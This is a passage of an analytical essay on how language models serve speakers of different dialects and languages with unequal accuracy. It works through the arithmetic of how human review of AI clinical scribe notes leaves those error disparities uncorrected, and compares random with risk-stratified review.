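Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used a program that rewrites standard American English by grammatical rules. In African American English, for example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying". They reworded three sets of questions in six varieties of English, left the answer options alone, and tested Gemma (2 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate of the three, gave these shares of correct answers:

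| Questions | Standard American English | African American English | Singaporean English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (queries from Google users) | 87.7% | 85.8% | 84.6% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 97.7% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MMLU (57 subjects, from accounting to religion) | 71.5% | 69.2% | 68.7% |

The losses are small in percentage points, but the ratio between error rates can be large, as with speech recognisers. On the science questions, Singaporean English raised the error rate from 2.3% to 3.9%, a 70% increase.

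Pan and colleagues' headline figure, a reduction in accuracy of up to 20%, comes from a different count. They took only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English and measured how many it still got right after rewording. Accuracy can only fall on this count, because it leaves out questions that went from wrong to right. With Gemma on MMLU, 21.6% of the correct answers became wrong in Singaporean English, but overall accuracy was 34.1% in both versions. About 7% of all questions went from right to wrong and about as many went the other way, as one would expect from a small model that is often guessing. The count shows that rewording can change an answer, but it exaggerates how much worse off the user is.

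The overall scores need care too. The biggest drop for GPT-4o-mini is 6.1 points, on MMLU in Chicano English. But the program changed only 6,772 of the roughly 11,700 questions for that dialect, and the comparison sets the score on those questions against the standard-English score on all of them. Of the changed questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly in standard English, it still got 95.2% right. The rewording therefore can't have cost more than 4.8 points, and the rest of the drop means that the changed questions were harder to start with. (Singaporean English doesn't have this problem, since the program changed nearly every question.)

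*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found much larger losses for African American English. The study used a language model to reword the questions and tested seven models, from 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen up to GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science, from 80.4% to 68.7% in the humanities and from 82.1% to 74.5% in science and mathematics. On logic puzzles it fell only from 63.8% to 62.0%. The models' explanations were also in simpler language when the question was in African American English.

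One study found a loss of about 2 points and another a loss of 14, probably in part because they reworded their questions differently, though the models and the mix of subjects also differ. Pan and colleagues cite research in which African American English written by people lowered accuracy more than text from their program did, so their figures may be too low. A language model can change a question's meaning when rewording it. When Zhou, Wan and colleagues converted their questions back into standard English, they found 93.7% semantic equivalence with the originals, so altered questions may account for some of the loss, though probably not most of it.

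Neither study used questions written by speakers of the dialect. Zhou, Wan and colleagues asked speakers of African American English to rate how realistic the study's sentences were, and the average rating was about 8 out of 10. Pan and colleagues used rules that describe spontaneous speech, and they note that people may write differently from how they talk. Someone who drops "is" in conversation may well include it when typing to a clinic.

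### Fluent and less fluent English

People who write in a second language may misspell words, organise a request badly or leave its purpose vague. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tried to separate these features with a dataset called FABLE. They started with real requests, typed to chatbots in Chinese, for help with writing tasks such as emails, summaries and stories. A language model translated each request into English several times, with instructions to vary the quality of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout), each on a scale from 1 to 4. One of the worst translations begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", and the best version of the same request has "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates". The researchers gave a sample of 5,000 of the dataset's 190,911 variants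 to 34 open models with 0.8 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies, but requests with poorer mechanics still tended to get worse replies. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 5. Replies scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for each level a request rose on a fluency scale, with the largest differences for content and mechanics, compared with about 0.21 points higher for a model ten times larger. If the effects add up, a request at the lowest level on all four scales in that analysis, which left out organisation, would get a reply about 0.8 to 1.4 points worse than a request at the highest level, though few real users would differ by that much.

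Lost information could explain some of this effect. The judge compared each reply with a fluent translation of the original request, so a reply would lose points for omitting a detail that a clumsy translation had dropped. However, human raters scored 100 of the translations 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, with almost no difference between the more and less fluent ones. Lost detail is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

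The ranking of the separate features is less certain. When Zhou, Lin and Jurgens compared pairs of requests with closely matched meanings on three models, requests with better grammar got slightly worse replies, and organisation made no difference. The judge's scores also agreed only moderately with those of two human raters (a correlation of 0.55). The main finding, that less fluent requests get somewhat worse replies, held in both analyses. It concerns the overall quality of help with writing, so a clinic couldn't use it to estimate how often a patient with weak English would get a false answer about ibuprofen.

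### Dialect compared with stated identity

A user can reveal who they are by saying so or by how they write. Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the two on the same task in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, 2,219 sentence fragments from Wikipedia, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and asked for a one-sentence response. Some requests opened with a biography of a male sales executive who was Black, White or Singaporean. Others had no biography and were written in plain English, African American English or Singaporean English.

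Qwen never refused, so the results on refusals concern Gemma alone. With the Black biography, Gemma failed to complete 630 of the fragments (28%). It failed on 116 (5%) when the request was in African American English, on 95 (4%) in plain English without a biography, and on 16 (under 1%) in Singaporean English. These counts exclude explicit refusals on policy grounds, which occurred only 38 times in the whole experiment.

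Haq and Saldías conclude that stated identity triggers safety filters and that dialect evades them. The replies fit this explanation poorly, because nearly all of the "refusals" were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, which looks more like confusion about the task. The White and Singaporean biographies account for another 848 of the "refusals", so adding any biography made a failure more likely. The word "Black" also mattered, because the biographies differed in only one word and the Black one raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points over the White one.

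The benefit of dialect is limited. African American English lowered refusals a great deal compared with the Black biography, but raised them slightly compared with plain English and no biography. Only Singaporean English did better than plain English. Each dialect also appeared in only one fixed sentence, and the Wikipedia fragment stayed in standard English. The African American English sentence began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". Another sentence in the same dialect might give a different result.

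In both the 2024 and 2026 experiments, stated identity affected some models and not others. Refusals rose sharply with Claude 3 Opus and Gemma, but not with GPT-4, Llama or Qwen. A clinic therefore can't infer from either study how its own assistant would respond to the woman who left school at 14, and would have to test the assistant.

### The language of the question

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews good reasons to expect a model to be less reliable in a language with little text on the internet. Each piece of training text slightly adjusts the model's parameters. Common patterns produce many consistent adjustments, while rare ones produce only a few, which later training can overwrite. The usual way of dividing text into tokens also favours English. It may split a word in a less common language into short fragments that mean little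 on their own.

The difference depends on the task. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, on translated questions and measured how much of a model's accuracy in the original language carries over. A score of 0.97 means that a model that always gets a question right in English gets it right about 97% of the time in other languages. The median score rose from 0.90 in older models to 0.97 in newer ones on school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on multiple-choice questions. Recall of facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia did not clearly improve.

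In measuring this rise, the researchers let a fitting procedure choose which recent models counted as "newer", and for the multiple-choice questions it grouped Claude Opus 4.7 with the older ones. Progress also appears when they divide the models strictly by date. Still, a clinic can't assume a recent model performs equally well across languages, since over all three tests Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.77.

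The gap is wider when a model has to carry out a task in several steps. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, Meta, August 2026) tested seven AI agents that handle emails, calendars and other apps on a simulated phone. It translated the tasks by machine into ten languages and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the tasks in English and 73.6% on average in the other languages. GPT-5.4 fell from 68.4% to 58.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 62.2% to 53.4%. Success dropped most in Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi.

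Flaws in the test account for part of this gap. When Caciolai and colleagues traced Claude's additional failures, they attributed 55% to the model, 35% to bad translations and 10% to the automatic marking. However, allowing three attempts makes the gap look smaller than a user would find it. On a single attempt, Claude's gap was 14 points. If the model caused 55% of that, about eight more tasks in every hundred fail because the user isn't writing in English.

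### Hallucination across thirty languages

One large study goes against this pattern. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, estimated hallucination rates in 30 languages for 11 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They found no correlation between a language's rate and the amount of text available in it. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest, 16.81%.

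These percentages are shares of tokens, not of answers. GPT-4 wrote more than 51,000 questions from Wikipedia articles, the models answered at length, and another model, the detector, marked the tokens that the article didn't support. The researchers then corrected for the detector's own mistakes. If H is the number of tokens it marked, N the number of tokens in all the answers, P the share of its marks that are right and R the share of hallucinated tokens that it finds, then

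hallucination rate = (P × H) / (R × N).

Suppose the detector marks 1,000 of 10,000 tokens as hallucinated, 80% of those marks are correct, and it finds 60% of all hallucinated tokens. Then 800 of the marked tokens are hallucinated, the total is about 1,333 (800 / 0.6), and the hallucination rate is 13.3%.

This hallucination rate can stay level while the answers get worse. A 100-token answer in which only the dose, one token, is wrong has a rate of 1% and could still harm the patient. A short answer that is true but doesn't address the question has a rate of zero. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether statements were correct, not whether answers covered what the user needed. They also found that models write longer answers in languages they handle well. So at an equal rate per token, an English speaker gets more invented material in total than a Sindhi speaker,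 and probably also more useful material.

The result has two other weaknesses. The questions for each language came from that language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi questions may simply have been easier than the Hebrew ones. Translating one set of questions into every language avoids this problem. The estimates also depend on how well the detector works in each language, which people had checked in only five languages, all with plenty of text. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found the expected gap, with models hallucinating 7% to 17% of tokens in Danish and 1% to 7% in English, depending on the model. Icelandic was also notably worse than English. But the benchmark's detector may raise more false alarms in smaller languages, which would widen the measured gap. It is still unclear whether models invent more per word in those languages, and the studies of translated tasks are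 a better guide to whether users get what they asked for.

### The strongest models of 2026

Published tests of the most capable models give only indirect evidence of how errors differ with a user's language. The benchmark *M-GATE* (August 2026) includes Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On hard passages in less common languages, Claude Fable 5 received translation scores of 0.92 out of 1 for Maltese but only 0.62 for Fijian. However, a model that translates Fijian clumsily could still understand a question in it.

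Tests of dialect lag further behind. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had trouble identifying varieties of English. A model could understand a request without identifying its dialect, just as a pharmacist can answer a customer's question without knowing where the customer grew up, so this result doesn't establish the paper's claim that a model that can't tell Nigerian from Canadian English can't reliably understand the request. Researchers do not appear to have published any test of how accurately the strongest models of late 2026 answer questions in different dialects, at different levels of fluency or from people who describe themselves differently. The losses measured in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 Turbo may have shrunk in newer models, as the language gap did for mathematics, or persisted, as it did for factual recall.

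## What identical review leaves uncorrected

Errors in a draft harm a patient only if nobody corrects them first, so unequal error rates need not lead to unequal records. A clinic that checks every patient's notes in the same way removes some of the errors, and it removes more from the notes that had more. Whether the patients with more errors in their drafts end up with error rates close to everyone else's depends on how many notes the reviewers read and how many of the errors they notice. A clinic usually knows how many notes its staff read but rarely knows how many errors they miss.

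### The arithmetic of equal review

When reviewers pick outputs at random, a group's residual error rate depends on its original error rate e, the review rate r and the catch rate c:

residual error rate = e(1 − rc).

Now compare two groups, A and B, where B has the higher error rate. If r and c are the same for both, the absolute gap after review is

e_B(1 − rc) − e_A(1 − rc) = (e_B − e_A)(1 − rc),

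so equal review shrinks the gap by the same factor as it shrinks each group's error rate. In the ratio, the factor (1 − rc) appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves e_B / e_A. Unless the reviewers catch everything, equal review doesn't change the ratio at all.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 9,500 are for a majority group of users and have an error rate of 1%, and 500 are for a minority group and have an error rate of 6%. That makes 95 wrong outputs for the majority and 30 for the minority. Reviewers can read 1,000 of the outputs, and they catch 80% of the errors in what they read.

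| Review | Majority, still wrong | Minority, still wrong | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 6.00% | 5.0 | 6 |
| 1,000 outputs at random, catch rate 80% | 0.92% | 5.52% | 4.6 | 6 |
| Every output, catch rate 80% | 0.20% | 1.20% | 1.0 | 6 |
| Every output, catch rate 80% for the majority and 50% for the minority | 0.20% | 3.00% | 2.8 | 15 |

With the budget of 1,000 checks, the reviewed outputs contain 12 or 13 errors. Reviewers correct ten of them, only two or three of which are in the minority's outputs. About 115 wrong outputs remain, 87 for the majority and 28 for the minority, so the minority has fewer errors in total, though it is still worse off per output. The rate matters to a user because it is the chance that their own record is wrong, while the total matters to a manager who wants as few wrong records as possible. The same 1,000 checks would correct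 more than ten errors if more of the checks went to the minority's outputs.

When reviewers catch only half of the minority's errors, the ratio rises from 6 to 15. Full review multiplies the original ratio by the ratio of the shares of errors that reviewers miss, here 50% divided by 20%, or 2.5. Catch rates of 98% and 95% would also raise the ratio to 15, but would leave the minority with an error rate of only 0.3%, so a rising ratio isn't always bad. Even in the last row of the table, full review halves the minority's error rate, which is much better for them than a careful check of one output in ten.

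Unequal catch rates matter much less when the review budget is small. If reviewers check a tenth of the outputs and catch half of the minority's errors, 5.7% of the minority's outputs stay wrong instead of 5.52%.

Equal review could also close the gap if the minority's errors were much easier to spot. With full review and an 80% catch rate for the majority, reviewers would have to catch about 97% of the minority's errors to equalize the two groups' remaining error rates. This is conceivable, because a garbled transcript is easy to notice. But to correct an error, the reviewer also has to find out what the person said.

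### Whether reviewers understand the speaker

Equal effort doesn't guarantee an equal catch rate, because the features of speech that confuse a recogniser may also confuse the person checking it.

The most direct evidence on dialect comes from court reporters, who type the official record of court proceedings. Their certifying organisations require 95% or 98% accuracy, but *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) found that reporters in Philadelphia fell well short of this with African American English. The team recorded nine native speakers reading sentences such as "When you tryna go to the store?" and played the recordings to 27 working reporters, a third of the city's official pool. The reporters heard each sentence twice, followed by ten seconds of silence, and said the sound was better than they were used to in court.

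The reporters got 82.9% of the words right and 59.5% of the sentences. In 31% of the sentences, their errors changed who did something, what it was, or when or where it happened. For example, one reporter transcribed "he don't be in that neighborhood" as "We going to be in this neighborhood". Experienced reporters did no better than newer ones, and Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones.

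The certification standard isn't a fair comparison, because the certification tests mainly use the speech of lawyers and judges, while the researchers chose sentences for their dialect features and played them without context. Professional transcription of ordinary telephone conversations is a better comparison. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) reviews experiments in which professionals got between 5% and 11% of the words wrong; the court reporters got 17% wrong. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the dialect itself probably made the reporters' work harder.

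Court reporters type from scratch, whereas a reviewer starts from a draft, which can supply a word the reviewer would have misheard or make a wrong word seem right. There is a little evidence on how much a second person improves a transcript. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), IBM had three professionals transcribe telephone calls and a fourth check their work. The check lowered the average error rate by only 5% to 20%. The checker may have had few clear mistakes left to correct, because when transcribers are very careful, nearly all of their remaining disagreements are judgment calls about contractions, hesitations and rapid speech.

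Listeners understand severely impaired speech much better when they know the speaker. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) concerns one Czech man with dysarthria and a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe for breathing. Listeners heard recordings of one to three words, in random order, and typed what they thought he said. The researchers scored their answers by character error rate, which is calculated like WER but with letters instead of words. Strangers averaged 118%, meaning they made more errors than there were letters. Four of his assistants averaged 71%, and the best of them reached 42%, significantly better than the recogniser the researchers had built for him.

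An outside reviewer working from this man's recording could correct almost nothing, no matter how much time the clinic allowed. The assistants' scores also understate how well they understand him in daily life, when most of them can watch him and ask him to repeat himself.

Many reviewers don't have a recording. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, notes that products differ in how long they keep the audio and that automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate. A reviewer who has only the text, and who wasn't at the visit, can't catch a plausible invented sentence and will rarely notice that something is missing. O´Kane and colleagues report that omissions may be especially hard to find even in simulations. The share of errors that reviewers catch for a group therefore depends on which kinds of errors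 the scribe makes for that group. If the scribe mostly invents fluent text during one patient's pauses and mostly misspells another patient's medicines, the same check will correct more of the misspellings.

### Rare errors and reviewers' attention

People who search for something rare often miss it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of trials. Participants missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets, respectively. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that even trained radiologists and airport security staff show this effect. In the worked example, 1.25% of all outputs are wrong, so errors are almost as rare as the targets in the 1% condition.

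*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between sensitivity, how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion, how much evidence they need before reporting a target. Rarity mainly changes the criterion. People can still tell a tumour from a shadow, but because they have come to expect shadows, they need more evidence before they report a tumour.

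Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Taking the majority opinion of seven students made this slightly worse, because students were wrong about these cells slightly more often than right, and a majority vote amplifies the more common answer. A second reader can still help with clinical notes, where one person who spots an error can correct it without winning a vote. If two readers each missed half of the errors independently, together they would miss a quarter, but their misses probably aren't independent, since both expect a clean note.

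It's uncertain how strongly the effect applies to someone checking notes. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target, but only if they got feedback on their answers. A clinician who signs a note usually gets no feedback about what they missed. However, the students in the blood cell experiment got no feedback in the main part of the task either. The researchers had told them how rare the cancerous cells were, and this expectation may have been enough to produce the effect. A clinician who has heard that the scribe is 99% accurate has also been told that errors are rare.

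There is also evidence for the opposite problem. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. When one type made up most of the images, people became less accurate on that type, whereas the low-prevalence effect predicts more mistakes on the rare one. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer, as students do when the answer on a multiple-choice test keeps being "B". A reviewer who responds this way to a long run of good notes might start to "correct" sentences that were right, and the residual error formula assumes this never happens.

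None of this is a reason to expect a lower catch rate for the worse-served group in particular. If notes arrive in a mixed queue and the reviewer can't tell whose they are, the rarity of errors affects the catch rate for both groups equally and the ratio stays at 6. If the reviewer knows that a note belongs to the man with aphasia and expects more errors in it, the low-prevalence effect should be weaker for his note than for that of the fluent patient before him. The effect is stronger evidence that an 80% catch rate is optimistic for everyone.

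### Over-reliance on drafts

Reviewers can also miss errors that are not rare, because they trust the draft too much. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians from a hospital system in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, either false statements or potentially harmful omissions.

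*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of 20 physicians failed to fix each error properly, and that they sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

These results correspond to a catch rate of 25% to 35%. If reviewers checked every output in the worked example and caught 30% of the errors, the minority would still have an error rate of 4.2%, compared with 1.2% at a catch rate of 80%. The errors were probably harder to catch in the simulation than they would be in a clinic, because the patients were fictitious and the physicians had no memory of them. But more than a fifth of the drafts were flawed, so rarity can't be the main reason the physicians missed so many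 errors.

### What clinicians change in scribes' drafts

Planting errors is the cleanest way to measure a catch rate, because the researcher knows what there was to find. For scribes in everyday use, most of the evidence is about edits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024, when 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply edit data for only 960 individual notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in these notes and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

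The 14.9% may include notes that physicians checked carefully, because a physician who reads a good draft and finds nothing to change leaves no more trace than one who signs without reading. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the 356 drafts they rated, so by their own standard, far more than 14.9% of drafts could have gone into the record unchanged.

Counting only the edits that correct an error wouldn't solve the problem. With full review, the share of notes that a physician corrects is e × c, the error rate times the catch rate. Corrections in 10% of notes could mean that the scribe made errors in 10% of them and the physician caught every one, or that it made errors in 40% and the physician caught a quarter, leaving 30% of the notes wrong. The edit log is the same in both cases, so two groups of patients can have the same correction rate but different error rates.

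Heavy editing doesn't reliably indicate errors either. The three ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. Yet in their 21 notes with edit data, the median share of words changed was 34.4%, about four times the figure for family practice. The samples are small and may not cover the same notes, but the specialists apparently rewrote drafts they considered free of errors.

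In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Some edits corrected facts, such as a dose or a drug name. Others added details that a specialist would want, turned a patient's words into medical terms, made a diagnosis sound less certain, or shortened the text. Changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", for example, makes a note more useful but doesn't necessarily correct an error by the AI scribe. Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited and compared them with the drafts, so the study gives no estimate of the errors that clinicians missed.

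Physicians in the Davis pilot varied widely in how much they edited. Specialty and personal style must explain part of this, but it's hard to believe that they all checked with equal care. Even when a clinic has one review rule for everyone, the check a patient gets depends on which doctor they see.

### Where the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% comes from

O'Kane and colleagues write that human review reduces clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) is the source of these figures, which describe a different kind of review from a clinician's check. If a clinician's check achieved the same reduction, the worst-served patients would have far less to worry about.

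Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health organisations dictated to a speech recogniser in 2016. The recordings contain only the physicians' dictation, not conversations with patients. A professional transcriptionist edited the recogniser's text, then returned it to the physician to review and sign. The researchers compared each version with a careful transcript of the recording.

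| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists made most of the improvement, removing 91% of the clinically significant errors. The physicians then removed about half of the rest. Both figures are net, since either group could also have introduced new errors. A clinic with an AI scribe normally has no transcriptionist, so only the physicians' step resembles review there. Physicians working alone might catch more than half of all errors, because the transcriptionists had already removed the easy ones. But the study doesn't show that a clinician's review alone reduces the share of notes with serious errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

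Some physicians appear to have barely looked at the notes before signing them. When the transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a conspicuous row of question marks for the physician to fill in, and 16 of the signed notes still contained these marks. In three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

Two trained annotators, whose only task was to find errors, independently marked the same 33 notes. Each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, although most of the errors that only one of them marked were minor changes to everyday words. The 80% catch rate in the worked example is roughly what these annotators achieved without the time pressure of seeing patients.

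### Review by someone who was in the room

A defender of uniform review could accept this evidence but reply that most of these reviewers were at a disadvantage. The court reporters heard isolated sentences from strangers, and the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation had never met the patients. The clinician who signs a scribe's note was at the visit, watched the man with aphasia point to his chest, waited through his pauses and could ask him whether they had understood. They also read every draft, so the review rate is 100%. If being present raises the catch rate to 95% for everyone, the minority in the worked example ends up with an error rate of 0.3%, and the ratio of 6 hardly matters.

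Some evidence supports this reply. The Czech man's assistants understood him far better than strangers did, even from recordings. In the Davis pilot, physicians rated drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and errors with a risk of serious harm in 5.3%. Clinicians who were present can evidently notice many errors when asked to look. However, nobody compared the ratings with recordings, so the figures exclude any errors that physicians had forgotten or overlooked. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the passage of time and the physician's own perspective could bias the ratings.

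The dictation study is the best evidence against the reply. The physicians had not only been present but had spoken the words themselves, and they still failed to correct about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them. Delay may be part of the reason, since the median time between getting the text back and signing it was almost a day, and the average was more than four days.

Careful checking also takes longer than many clinics allow. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A clinician with two minutes for every patient may correct the one or two errors in a fluent speaker's note but run out of time on a note with six, leaving a larger share of that patient's errors uncorrected.

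Having been at the visit does not help a clinician catch errors in words they never understood. In the simulated visits that Rabotin and colleagues studied, a clinician who spoke no Spanish could not have known that the interpreter had left out the patient's hearing loss, and would have signed a note that listed hearing loss as absent. Something similar can happen when a patient has severe dysarthria or aphasia, if the clinician guesses at an answer and the scribe records the same guess.

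Researchers don't appear to have measured how many errors clinicians catch in scribes' notes for patients with speech impairments compared with other patients. The difference probably depends on how the clinic works. A clinician who repeats each answer back to the man with aphasia and goes through the draft with him before he leaves might catch nearly every error. If the same clinician signs the man's note with all the others at the end of the day, the invented sentence will look like something he could have said.

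## Directing review to where errors are likelier

A clinic that checks a random tenth of its notes spends most of its review time on notes without errors. Risk-stratified review moves some of that time to notes where errors are more likely or more harmful. If someone already reads every note, the clinic can, for example, allow more time for higher-risk drafts, send them to a second reader, or have the clinician go through them with the patient.

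The gain can be large or close to nothing, depending on how the clinic picks the outputs that get extra review and whether reviewers can fix the errors they find.

### Four ways to choose what to review

The simplest rule directs extra review by group membership. The clinic might check notes more closely for every patient with a recorded speech disorder. Staff can follow this rule without analysing recordings, but it treats everyone in the group alike. Commercial recognisers transcribe mild dysarthria nearly as well as typical speech but get more than half the words wrong in severe dysarthria, so many of the extra checks would go to notes that don't need them. The rule also misses patients whose disorder isn't in their records.

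A clinic can instead choose what to review by a feature of the recording, such as long pauses, background noise or the presence of an interpreter. This covers anyone whose recording has the feature, with or without a diagnosis. But the feature has to predict errors well, and pauses do so only weakly. In Koenecke and colleagues' regression, the odds of a hallucination were about 2.6 times as high for a segment that was almost all silence as for one with no silence, other things being equal, and few recordings differ by that much.

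A score for each output can distinguish between two notes for the same patient. The recogniser's confidence is one such score, and the amount by which two transcripts of the same recording differ is another. When these scores work, they are the most precise basis for directing review, but they can work less well for the groups that most need them.

Finally, a clinic can direct review by stakes, checking every note that changes a dose or records an allergy, however reliable the scribe usually is. This doesn't require predicting errors. But if reviewers check all dose changes equally, the man with aphasia is still as many times likelier than a fluent patient to be left with a wrong dose as he was before review. The clinic can use stakes to judge which errors matter most, but it still needs one of the other bases to find them.

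### The worked example with the checks moved

In the worked example, the system produces 9,500 outputs for the majority with an error rate of 1%, and 500 for the minority with an error rate of 6%. Reviewers can check 1,000 outputs and catch 80% of the errors in them. Suppose they now check all 500 of the minority's outputs and a random 500 of the majority's.

| Use of the 1,000 checks | Majority, still wrong | Minority, still wrong | Wrong outputs left |
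|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92% | 5.52% | 115 |
| All 500 minority outputs and 500 others | 0.96% | 1.20% | 97 |

The same amount of work now corrects 28 errors instead of 10. The minority has about 22 fewer wrong outputs and the majority about 4 more. The ratio of the two error rates falls from 6 to 1.25, which equal review could not achieve at any review rate.

Moving checks from majority to minority outputs helps because a check on a minority output corrects 0.048 errors on average (6% × 80%), compared with 0.008 for a check on a majority output. This advantage disappears only if reviewers catch fewer than about 13% of the minority's errors, one sixth of the 80% they catch for the majority. The physicians who reviewed draft replies to patients in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught a larger share than that, but strangers transcribing the speech of the Czech man with dysarthria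 and a tracheostomy might not.

In a clinic that already reads every draft once with an 80% catch rate, six errors remain in the minority's 500 notes and 19 in the majority's 9,500. A second reading of the minority's notes, at the same catch rate, would correct about five more errors. Spent on 500 of the majority's notes, it would correct less than one. (The real numbers would probably be lower in both cases, because the errors that survive a first reading tend to be the hard ones.)

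### Why the same method fails on the aphasia recordings

The worked example has a small group with a high error rate, but the recordings in *Careless Whisper* meet neither condition. Speakers with aphasia supplied 5,335 of the 13,140 segments (41%) and 92 of the 187 segments in which Whisper invented text (49%). A reviewer who checked all of their segments and no others would see those 92 problem segments, compared with about 76 if the same number of segments were chosen at random. The other 95 would go unreviewed because they came from people without aphasia.

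Even this small advantage assumes that every segment takes equally long to check. Segments from speakers with aphasia lasted 15.5 seconds on average, compared with 7.8 seconds for the controls, and made up 23 of the nearly 40 hours of audio. A reviewer who listened to all of it would find about four problem segments per hour among the speakers with aphasia and between five and six per hour among the controls. Directing review to people with aphasia would therefore find fewer problem segments per hour of listening than picking segments at random. If software skipped the silences, the reviewer would find about seven per hour in each group.

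A short formula shows when group membership is worth using. Let p be the group's share of all outputs and k the ratio of its error rate to everyone else's. The overall error rate is then 1 + p(k − 1) times the rate outside the group, so a check on a member of the group finds

k / (1 + p(k − 1))

times as many errors as a check on a random output. The table gives this number for several cases.

| Ratio of error rates | Group is 5% of outputs | Group is 20% | Group is 40% |
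|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Group-based review catches many more errors than the same amount of uniform review only when the group is small and its error rate is much higher than everyone else's. A large group makes up so much of the total that checking it is much like checking everyone. If the error rates are close, a check on the group is only slightly more likely to find an error than a check elsewhere.

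When the group is small, extra review for it misses most errors because they occur outside the group. In the worked example, 95 of the 125 original errors are in the majority's outputs, where extra review for the minority can't catch them. Aphasia is also far rarer in the general population than in a research archive, affecting about 0.6% of people in the United States. With the ratio of 1.4 from 2023, a clinic whose patients matched that population could check every recording from people with aphasia and still cover less than 1% of its hallucinations. That may still be worth doing for those patients, but it would barely reduce the clinic's total errors.

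### What a single check is worth

So far the calculations have mostly used the probability of an error. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking outputs by a fuller measure:

review value = (probability of error × chance of repair × severity) / review cost.

The chance of repair is the catch rate for a particular output. Severity is the harm the error would do, and the cost is usually the reviewer's time. When these three factors are the same for every output, the rule reduces to checking the outputs most likely to contain errors first.

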